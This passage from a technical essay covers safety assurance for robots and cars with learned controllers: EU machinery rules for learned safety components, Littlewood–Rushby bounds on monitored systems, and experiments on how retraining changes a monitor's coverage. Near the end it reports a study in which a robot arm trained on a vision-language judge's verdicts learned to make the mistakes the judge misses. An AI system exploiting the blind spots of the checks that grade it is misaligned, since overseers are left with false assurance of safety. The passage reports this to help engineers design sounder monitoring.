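Carmakers have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), and a Chinese-led project aims to add measurable limits. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report, project researcher Li Bo gives a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Li wants to divide this limit among the AI subsystems for different situations.

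One incident in 10,000 hours is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. The two rates are not directly comparable, since an incident need not be a dangerous failure of a safety function. At that rate, 1,000 cars driving day and night could have 876 incidents a year. Dividing the figure among subsystems is harder for AI than for electronics, because the failure rate of a neural network that processes camera images differs between sunshine and fog, while a memory chip's stays about the same.

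### The EU's rules for learned safety components

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation covers robots and other machines but not road vehicles or aircraft. Machines with learned safety functions may need a different approval procedure from machines with conventional ones.

A manufacturer can itself assess logic units that ensure safety functions, such as a processor with a hand-written distance monitor, and protective devices that detect people. To do so, it must follow harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised for this purpose, and the standards must cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

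A notified body must always assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If such a system is built into a machine and not sold separately, the notified body assesses only that system. Robot makers therefore have a reason to keep learned software out of the safety function, since a learned controller alone probably doesn't trigger this assessment if a conventional monitor ensures safety.

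It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks it does, because the network's behaviour developed during training and is hard to predict. On this reading, nearly every safety function based on machine learning would need assessment by a notified body. But the term could cover only systems that keep changing in service. Intertek's view is not official guidance, and Intertek sells assessments, so manufacturers should not treat the question as settled.

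For a camera that detects people, the choice between the two readings may make little difference at first. Even under the narrower reading, the manufacturer can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation.

The regulation also sets requirements for the control system, several of which match the remedies described above. A fault in the hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. A machine may not change the settings of its safety functions in a dangerous way while it learns. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record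 data on safety decisions, and the manufacturer must make this data available for a year. A separate monitor with fixed limits is a natural way to meet the rule on movement space, because its limits don't depend on what the network has learned.

Under the European Union's original AI Act, a machine with a learned safety component would eventually have had to meet the Act's detailed rules for high-risk AI as well as the machinery rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

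Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the change because learned safety components in machines no longer fall directly under the AI Act's strict requirements. EUROGIP is less critical. It describes the aim as reorganizing the obligations, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The change does not obviously create a longer gap, since KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the same date, 2 August 2028, for the AI Act's rules on AI built into other products.

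There will still be a period of about 18 months in which the new Machinery Regulation applies without detailed requirements for AI. During that time, a notified body assessing a learned person detector will have to work mainly from general rules, such as the rule that faults must not lead to hazardous situations. These rules do not specify how many people the detector may miss.

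## How much confidence does a verified monitor add?

By a plausible estimate, a verified monitor cuts the accident rate by a factor of about 100. A stronger proof would reduce it very little further, because most of the remaining accidents come from faults that the monitor shares with the controller. The estimate uses the probability that the monitor has any design fault, because multiplying the monitor's failure rate by the controller's gives the wrong answer.

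### Why multiplying failure rates goes wrong

Suppose the warehouse robot's network mishandles 1 in 1,000 encounters with people, and the monitor would also miss 1 in 1,000. Both would fail in one encounter in a million only if their failures were independent, but some encounters are hard for both.

Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, for example because somebody in dark clothing is crouching behind a pallet. The network and the monitor each fail in 10% of the hard encounters and never in the easy ones, so each still fails in 1 in 1,000 overall. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of encounters. That is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the multiplication suggests. In general,

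P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA and pB are the overall failure probabilities of the controller and the monitor, and θA and θB are their failure probabilities in a particular kind of encounter. The covariance measures how much θA and θB rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 0.000099 and makes up nearly all of the result, even if the two components share no sensor and were built by different teams.

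Experiments in the 1980s and early 1990s found that programs written by different people for the same task do not fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby, who recount this work, think many engineers drew too negative a conclusion from it. In experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, a second version still brought considerable benefits on average.

An average doesn't give the covariance for a particular robot, though. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, point out that measuring this dependence directly seems as hard as testing the whole system, which the calculation was supposed to avoid.

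### The probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby's alternative grew out of work that one of them did in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two protection systems can shut its reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might claim that its design has no faults at all. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that claim as certain but might accept it as very probable.

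Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the simple component by its probability of imperfection, which is the probability that it has at least one design fault that could make it fail in service. A perfect component, in this sense, never fails through a design fault, however long it runs. For a controller and a monitor, the argument has three steps:

1. An accident happens only if the controller fails and the monitor misses it. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so every accident requires a controller failure and an imperfect monitor.
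2. Nobody knows how many hazards an imperfect monitor would miss. To be safe, assume that it misses all of them. The probability of an accident is then at most the probability that the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect.
3. The monitor's design is either perfect or imperfect, and this is the same in every encounter. It therefore has no bearing on whether the controller fails in this one, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

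The result is

P(accident) ≤ pA × pB,

where pB is now the monitor's probability of imperfection. With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², an accident happens in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters. Hard cases no longer matter, because a design fault does not come and go with the difficulty of the encounter.

The drawback is that step 2 is pessimistic. If engineers know that a monitor misses some hazards, pB is 1 and the monitor gets no credit. This affects every monitor that relies on a trained network to recognize people. Littlewood and Povyakalo confirm that none of these results apply when both components are too complex to be claimed perfect. For such pairs, *Conservative bounds for the pfd* derives a cautious estimate for the whole system and updates it as the system handles demands without failing.

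### What the bound means for a fleet

Suppose the controllers of 1,000 robots each fail dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor's probability of imperfection is 10⁻³. The fleet runs day and night, for a total of 8.76 million hours a year. Without monitors, it would have about 8,760 dangerous failures a year; with them, the bound is about 9.

That 9 is an average of two outcomes, because all the robots run the same monitor. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 99.9% chance that the monitor prevents every failure and a 0.1% chance that it prevents none. In reality, a faulty monitor would probably still catch most hazards, and the operator would stop the fleet after the first few accidents.

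This makes a claim of perfection more useful than the average number of accidents suggests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* that the probability of perfection is a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over a period of any length. If the fleet instead had a constant accident rate of 10⁻⁶ per robot-hour, it would also average about 9 accidents a year, but would have only a 0.02% chance of a year without one.

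### How dependence returns through the assessor's beliefs

Littlewood and Rushby distinguish chance in the world from an assessor's uncertainty about the world. An assessor who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Not knowing whether the coin is fair adds a second uncertainty, which many tosses would reduce. The three-step derivation deals only with chance in the world, because it treats pA and pB as known numbers.

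Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the hazards. If they did, pA = 10⁻⁴ and pB = 10⁻³. If they did not, both numbers are 100 times larger. The assessor's averages are then 1.09 × 10⁻³ for pA and 1.09 × 10⁻² for pB, which multiply to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times higher, because both numbers are large when the developers did not understand the hazards. Test results can also link the two numbers, since a controller failure that suggests a misunderstood requirement gives the assessor reason to trust the monitor less too.

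Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability C that a shared mistake makes both components fail, and to treat everything else as independent:

P(accident) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

The capital letters stand for the assessor's averages, excluding the shared mistakes. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Some researchers argue that the difficulty of some cases should not link an assessor's beliefs about the network to those about the monitor, because a machine-checked proof covers easy and hard cases alike. This is convincing for the monitor's logic, but not for hard cases that fall outside the proof's assumptions. For example, if the robot's network keeps steering toward glass doors, an assessor should also ask whether the laser scanner detects glass.

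Littlewood and Povyakalo show that multiplying the averages is safe if the assessor first raises each by one standard deviation. In the example above, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the correct 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

### The formulas for a monitored machine

A reactor's shutdown system acts only on rare demands, while a robot's controller works continuously, and its monitor can also do harm by intervening. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the model to rates per hour:

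missed hazards ≤ M1 + FA × PB1

false alarms ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2

risk ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FA | Dangerous failures of the controller per hour, apart from those in M1 |
| PB1 | Probability that the monitor has a design fault that could make it miss a hazard |
| M1 | Missed hazards per hour caused by parts that controller and monitor share, such as a sensor |
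| FB2 | False alarms per hour from a monitor whose design is imperfect in this respect |
| PB2 | Probability that the monitor has a design fault that could cause false alarms |
| M2 | False alarms per hour caused by shared parts |
| c1, c2 | Worst-case cost of a missed hazard and of a false alarm |

For simplicity, the formulas leave out random hardware faults. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails unnoticed at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With daily tests, the monitor is out of action for about 6 millionths of the time, so at FA = 10⁻³ these faults add only 6 × 10⁻⁹ missed hazards per hour. With yearly tests, they add 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

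### A worked example

Let FA = 10⁻³ per hour, PB1 = 10⁻³ and M1 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. The rate of missed hazards is then at most

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one in about 91,000 hours. Without the monitor it would be 1.01 × 10⁻³.

| Change | FA | PB1 | M1 | Bound per hour | Per year among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 96 |
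| Proof 1,000 times more credible | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 88 |
| Proof ten times less credible | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 175 |
| Controller fails a tenth as often | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 88 |
| Controller fails ten times as often | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 175 |
| A tenth of the shared faults | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 18 |
| Five times the shared faults | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 447 |
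| A tenth of the shared faults, proof ten times more credible | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 |

Making the proof a thousand times more credible lowers the bound by only 9%, while halving the shared faults would lower it by 45%. A better proof has little effect once PB1 is much smaller than M1/FA, which is 1% here. M1/FA is roughly the share of the controller's dangerous failures whose cause also affects the monitor. That share could easily be higher than 1% if the robot's controller and monitor both depend on one laser scanner.

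A better-trained controller also helps little unless the training addresses the shared weakness. For example, a network that learns to slow down in dust, where the scanner works badly, would reduce both M1 and FA.

The formula also assumes that the monitor checks the right condition. If the arm also drops boxes on people 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, a monitor that only prevents collisions won't stop those failures, however good its proof is, and the total rises to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

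### What false alarms do to the total risk

Only the monitor can raise a false alarm, so PB2 is not multiplied by a low controller failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby therefore conclude that either PB2 must be very small, such as 10⁻⁶, or false alarms must do little damage. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would raise only about one false alarm in 1,000 hours, a PB2 of about 10⁻³ could be enough.

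Many robot monitors don't fit this part of the model, because they raise false alarms by design. A monitor that assumes the weakest possible brakes will often stop a robot whose brakes are fine. For these monitors PB2 is 1, and engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate. This is easy, since a robot with ten false alarms an hour produces 240 in a day.

If a missed hazard costs $1 million, the monitor in the worked example reduces the expected cost of missed hazards from $1,010 to $11 per operating hour. Ten false alarms an hour, at 10 cents each in lost work, add $1 an hour. But if the robot is a humanoid, and one false alarm in 1,000 ends in a fall that costs $50,000, the falls add $500 an hour. That is half of what the monitor saves, so twice as many falls would cancel the benefit.

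### Where a value for PB1 could come from

Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple component that engineers have analysed thoroughly. They admit that, because the idea was new, they had "little idea what values might be assessed in practice". An assessor would consider how complex the monitor is, how much of it the analysis covers, and whether the verification tools are sound.

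A monitor with a valid proof can still fail, because its specification may be wrong. For example, an engineer could copy the misprinted switching distance from the NASA drone article and prove that the code implements it correctly, but the drone would brake too late.

Suppose an assessor puts the probability of a mistake at 1 in 200 for the specification, 1 in 1,000 for the code outside the proof, and 1 in 10,000 for the proof software. Adding these shows that PB1 is at most about 0.0061. Flawless proof software would lower this bound only to 0.0060, so reviewing the specification again would be a better use of time than improving the proof software.

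A developer's record with earlier products is another source of evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study how to use operating experience with similar systems in this way in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*. By the 3/N rule, 300 comparable monitors without a design fault would support a probability of imperfection below 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 monitors. Both figures assume that any design fault would have been found by now.

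Ordinary programs are far from this standard. Zhao and colleagues report that 21 of the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed at least once in testing. If that rate were typical, verification and simplicity would have to reduce the probability of imperfection from about 78% to 0.1%.

Aircraft guidelines already give credit for monitors in a similar way. Littlewood and Rushby report that a system can reach the highest assurance level, A, with a main channel developed only to level C, if its monitor meets level A. They see their formulas as a possible mathematical basis for such rules.

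### Claim limits

Some assessors refuse to accept very small failure probabilities, whatever the evidence. They commonly accept nothing below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, according to a 1998 British report cited by Littlewood and Rushby. Britain's 2006 nuclear safety principles recommended a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Such a limit makes sense if some doubt about the requirements always remains. But it conflicts with some industries' targets, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems. Zhao and colleagues mention a British reactor design for which the claimed failure probability was 10⁻⁹ per demand for several safety systems combined.

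Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether such targets are unrealistic or their term C is too crude because it combines real shared faults with links between the assessor's beliefs. They consider monitors less affected because M1 covers only shared sensors and mechanisms, which good design can make very reliable. That seems optimistic if the same people decide what the controller should do and what the monitor should check. Littlewood and Rushby themselves describe the A340 fuel emergency as essentially a common-cause failure that began with a mistaken concept.

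A limit per demand also differs from a rate per hour. If the controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per failure corresponds to an M1 of 10⁻⁸ per hour. The M1 of 10⁻⁵ in the worked example is a thousand times higher. With M1 = 10⁻⁸, the bound would be 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of that would come from doubts about the monitor, so a more credible proof would lower it substantially. Whether to invest in the proof or in separate sensors therefore depends on M1, which somebody has to estimate for each machine.

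### Working with partial beliefs

Few assessors can fully describe their beliefs about two probabilities and how those beliefs are linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo ask for only one statement about each probability, such as "I am 95% confident that the controller fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters". Littlewood and Rushby summarize the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is also 95% confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻², the claims multiply to 10⁻⁷ and the two 5% doubts add up to 10%. The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that accidents happen in fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters, however the two beliefs are linked.

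We can conclude little from the same statements about the average accident probability, which could be as high as 5%. It reaches 5% if both 5% doubts concern the same scenario, in which the controller always fails and the monitor is certainly imperfect.

The assessor can avoid this by stating upper limits that the controller's failure rate and the probability of imperfection certainly do not exceed. If these limits are 1 in 1,000 encounters and 10%, the bound on the average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (Littlewood and Povyakalo print 10⁻⁵, but one term in their calculation is 100 times too large.) For a learned controller, the first limit is fairly easy to justify, because testers can observe failures that happen once in 1,000 encounters.

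### "Quasi-perfect" monitors

If a test reveals a fault, the monitor is not perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole monitor instead of repairing it. Passing a test hardly ever supports a claim of perfection, because the monitor may still have a fault that shows up once in a billion encounters.

*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, models how much failure-free operation should raise an assessor's confidence. In an example from the 2017 paper that starts with a probability of perfection of at least 90%, 1,000 passed tests limit the probability of imperfection to 4.7%, and 100,000 limit it to 2.8%. After 10 million passed tests, the limit is still 2.8%, because the cautious calculation attributes the remaining doubt to faults too rare for any test to find.

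Such rare faults may not matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a component quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below a small number ε. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect system would have at least a 99% chance of handling all of them. The bound becomes

P(accident) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB,

where pB is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect. If ε is zero, this is the original formula.

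With ε = 10⁻⁶ and the same starting beliefs, 100,000 passed tests limit pB to 2.5%, much as before, but 10 million reduce it to about 1 in a million. The advantage appears once the number of tests exceeds 1/ε.

The fleet of 1,000 robots would face about 87,600 dangerous controller failures in ten years. For a 99% chance that the monitor misses none of them, ε has to be about 10⁻⁷, so the monitor would have to pass roughly 10 million tests or more. That would take far too long with real robots, but a computer can quickly simulate that many encounters for a monitor that only compares a few distances and speeds. However, the simulation must include different kinds of encounters in the same proportions as in real use. If the simulator feeds the monitor perfect distances, the result covers only the monitor's logic, so it doesn't account for errors such as a scanner missing dark clothing.

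### A successful intervention does not prove perfection

*Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that the pessimistic assumption in step 2, that an imperfect monitor misses every hazard, leads to overconfidence when assessors use it to learn from experience. Suppose the network steers toward a pallet and the monitor brakes in time. Under this assumption, an imperfect monitor would not have braked, so assessors would conclude from one successful intervention that the monitor is certainly perfect.

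Stopping for a pallet is no evidence that the monitor would also stop for a crouching person. Popov finds that the method reliably remains conservative only if neither the controller nor the monitor fails during the observations. If the monitor fails even once, its probability of perfection drops to zero, and the machine counts as no safer than its controller alone.

This is a bigger problem for robots than for reactors. At one dangerous controller failure per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night has 24 such failures a day, and the monitor should stop nearly all of them. The formula still gives a valid bound if assessors have justified the values of FA and PB1 in other ways, but they cannot use it to derive PB1 from a log of successful interventions. The log can help them estimate the share of hazards that the monitor caught among those that occurred.

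Popov also recommends recording the failures of each component separately. In some of his numerical examples, an assessment that recorded only whether the whole system failed gave more optimistic results than one that modelled both components. He thinks these problems may be avoidable and suggests looking for other ways to combine perfection with conservative assessment.

### Applications to self-driving cars

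Researchers have applied related methods to learned controllers, mainly in self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that road tests can support claims of very low accident rates only if assessors already have strong reasons for confidence. A safety subsystem that does not depend on the car's machine learning can provide part of this confidence, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The paper proposes conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the few beliefs an assessor can justify, assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit them, and updates these with the test results.

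Such prior confidence can reduce the accident-free operating time needed to show that a machine is safe. Suppose that verification and sensor tests make an assessor 90% sure that the monitored warehouse robot has practically no chance of an accident, leaving a 10% probability that its accident rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour or more. About 75,000 hours without an accident would reduce that 10% to 5%, while the 3/N rule requires 300,000 hours for 95% confidence. But the initial 90% has to cover the whole machine, including its sensors and brakes, as well as the list of hazards.

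*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests in which a few failures occur, and lists verification results for safety subsystems among the evidence it can use. Popov points out that it assesses the car as a whole, without modelling the controller and monitor separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) focuses more on the monitor. It considers a design in which one channel proposes actions, another checks them, and a third takes over if necessary.

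The 2026 paper also describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues in which developers deploy vehicles in stages and use the evidence from each stage to justify the next. In the robot example, running 20 robots day and night for six months would reduce the doubt from 10% to 4.4%. If the accident rate were 10⁻⁵ per hour, these 20 robots would have about 0.9 accidents in that time, compared with about 44 if the company started with all 1,000.

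## Does the monitor stay as effective when the controller is retrained?

Retraining the controller can change a monitor's coverage even if the monitor stays the same. Coverage is the share of the controller's would-be accidents that the monitor prevents, so it depends on which accidents the controller would cause.

In a hypothetical example, the warehouse robot's network would cause 100 crashes a year without the monitor, which prevents 90% of them, leaving 10. After retraining, the network would cause only 40, but the monitor prevents only 70% of them, leaving 12. The robot now crashes slightly more often, even though the network itself is much safer. A developer who assumed that the monitor still prevented 90% of crashes would have expected 4.

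This could happen if the monitor prevents every crash into a shelf but none into a glass door, because the laser passes through the glass. Before retraining, the network would cause 90 shelf crashes and 10 glass crashes, and afterwards 28 and 12. If the glass crashes had stayed at 10, coverage would still have fallen, to 74%, but the robot would have been as safe as before. More generally, if the controller would cause nᵢ crashes of type i and the monitor prevents a fixed share cᵢ of them, the number left is

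Σ nᵢ(1 − cᵢ).

This sum can rise only if at least one type of crash becomes more common. Falling coverage alone doesn't make a machine more dangerous, but it makes estimates based on the old coverage too optimistic.

### Five versions of a simulated driver

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found no earlier study of this effect, so they looked for it in the driving simulator CARLA. Their controller was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to steering, and they saved it at five stages of its training. The monitor used a simulated lidar and no machine learning. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from two successive scans, and braked when the car got too close to them.

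Each version of the network first drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, and each trip ended when the car crashed or arrived. The trips were divided equally among four levels of traffic: normal, twice the pedestrians, twice the vehicles, and twice both. The researchers recorded every command and then replayed the trips with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never reached the hazard, and the monitor would have been credited with preventing a crash it had not detected.

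| Training stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic:** crashes per km without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| **Twice the vehicles:** crashes per km without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
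| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The monitor made every version of the controller safer. But with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both ran without the monitor, and 18% more often when both ran with it. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car had 0.154 crashes per km with the second version and 0.174 with the fifth. Applying the coverage measured on the second version to the fifth would have given an estimate of 0.107, 39% too low.

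The drop in coverage is probably too large to be chance, given 600 trips per version at each traffic level. The rise in the monitored car's crash rate is less certain at any one level, though it appeared at all four. If the monitor handled each type of crash as well as before, the fifth version must have caused more of some type that the monitor often missed. Terrosi and colleagues did not sort the crashes by type, so we don't know which type it was.

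The car was also far from roadworthy, since even the fifth version crashed every 2 to 3 km without the monitor. All five versions came from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

The simulation also leaves out any harm from false alarms. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of steps. At ten steps per second, a real car with this monitor would brake unnecessarily every 10 to 25 seconds on average.

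### Fewer failures that are harder to detect

The closest later experiment concerns a monitor that judges whether a robot has succeeded but cannot stop it. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that puts a small cube into a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from the final camera image whether the cube was in place. In one common failure, the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The low front camera shows this clearly when the cube is above the tray's rim, but the rim can hide the gap beneath a cube held lower.

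The researchers trained the controller only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the judge's mistakes could not affect the training. The trained controller had a success rate of 97.0%, compared with 66.8% for an untrained controller.

| Cube still in the gripper | Untrained controller: failures in 10,000 attempts | Missed by the judge | Trained controller: failures in 10,000 attempts | Missed by the judge |
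|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the rim | 499 | 431 (86%) | 91 | 82 (90%) |
| Above the rim | 1,093 | 66 (6%) | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| Total | 1,592 | 497 (31%) | 175 | 86 (49%) |

The judge missed about the same share of easy failures and of hard failures as before. Its overall miss rate rose because training removed 92% of the easy failures but only 82% of the hard ones. The number of missed failures still fell by more than 80%. In Terrosi's experiment, by contrast, missed crashes per kilometre rose between the second and fifth versions.

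Guan and colleagues established this for only one combination of judge, task and camera. Their controller was a script with a few adjustable numbers, and a neural network might change differently. Part of the shift also came from the way they readjusted the script. Fitting it to all its attempts, successful or not, already raised the average miss rate from 31% to 41%.

### When the controller learns to lean on the monitor

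In both experiments, the monitor did not affect training. But developers often train with the monitor switched on, as with shields. If the monitor always brakes before the robot hits a pallet, training includes no collisions, and the network may not learn to avoid them.

In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) observed this with a small wheeled robot that had to drive around an obstacle to reach a goal. A network trained with a control barrier function correcting its actions reached the goal reliably. When the researchers switched the barrier function off, the network drove the robot straight through the obstacle, both in simulation and on the real robot. Fading out the corrections during training solved the problem. The network first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle by itself.

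Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, studied this on a larger scale. They trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, varying the monitor, the learning algorithm and the reward, with ten random starting points for each combination. They then tested each controller with and without its monitor. These are some of the results for one learning algorithm, PPO:

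| Task | How the monitor decides | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D | Simulates the fallback | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 2D | Checks a fixed boundary | No | 85% | 83% |
| Docking in 2D | Checks a fixed boundary | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| Docking in 3D | Simulates the fallback | No | 50% | 44% |
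| Docking in 3D | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on the monitor, partly by chance, and that penalizing interventions makes this less likely.

Success rates can hide how much a controller depends on its monitor. The controller in the third row succeeds almost as often without the monitor, but when the monitor was present, it intervened in 242 of the 349 steps in an average approach. Without the monitor, the controller broke the safety rules, which limit its speed, 155 times per approach. With the penalty, interventions and violations each fell to about one per approach, although docking took twice as long.

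### Retraining after an intervention

Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use interventions to improve the controller while the machine is running. When the network proposes a command that would take the machine out of the recoverable set, the following happens:

1. The monitor switches to the fallback controller, as in ordinary Simplex.
2. The network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out. The software simulates what each would have done.
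3. The learning algorithm gives commands that would have left the recoverable set a large penalty, rewards good ones, and updates the network.
4. Once the machine is well inside the recoverable set, or a simulation predicts no new intervention soon, the updated network takes over again.

The safety guarantee holds throughout retraining. In simulation, a rover crossing an obstacle field triggered the monitor in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 small updates to the controller's neural network. The researchers then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 before the updates to 8 after them, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Ordinary training on 3 million more samples helped less than these updates.

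The penalty matters because the network has to learn from its own bad commands. Phan and colleagues also trained pendulum controllers on the safe commands that replaced their bad ones. These controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Similarly, when Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO controllers on corrected commands, the controllers kept the pendulum up for an average of only 65 of 200 steps without the monitor.

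However, retraining after interventions can only remove failures that the monitor detects. If the warehouse robot drives toward a glass door and the monitor does not react, the learning algorithm receives no penalty. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 would-be crashes, and retraining eliminates 80 of those 90. That leaves 20 would-be crashes, including the 10 that the monitor misses. Coverage has dropped from 90% to 50%, but the number of accidents is still 10.

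Retraining could also make the monitor less effective, because a penalty for interventions favours routes on which the monitor does not intervene, including routes past obstacles that its scanner cannot detect. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether training on the monitor's alerts would reduce its coverage further.

A separate experiment by Guan and colleagues suggests that retraining might teach a controller to make the mistakes its monitor misses. They trained a robot arm on the attempts that a vision-language model judged successful. In one setting, the trained arm put the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts, a mistake that the judge tended to miss. When the researchers shuffled the judge's errors at random among the attempts, the figure was only 1.2%. The difference was clear in four of eight settings.

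### Keep the monitor or remove it?

Some developers train with a monitor and then remove it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier function with a reward for not needing it during training. The humanoid robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a monitor. Monitors are harder to run on humanoids, which have little spare computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. But removing the monitor also removes the guarantee. *HULK* (2026), which uses a similar method for humanoids that push and pull heavy objects, acknowledges this.

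Other approaches use the same monitor during training and in use. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that this prevented violations during training and improved the final performance of the monitored machine. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions by the monitor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training, a controller with a monitor can perform as well as one that learned the safety rules directly.

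When the controller depends on the monitor, the system loses a layer of protection, even if the monitor stays on. The Littlewood–Rushby bound on missed hazards is M1 + FA × PB1, where FA is the controller's rate of dangerous failures and PB1 is the monitor's probability of imperfection. Dependence raises FA. In the earlier worked example, PB1 was 10⁻³ and the second term was 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the controller has learned to let the monitor brake for it and would otherwise crash once an hour, that term rises to 10⁻³ per hour. Developers should therefore keep the monitor on but train the controller as if the monitor might fail.

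### Which guarantees survive retraining

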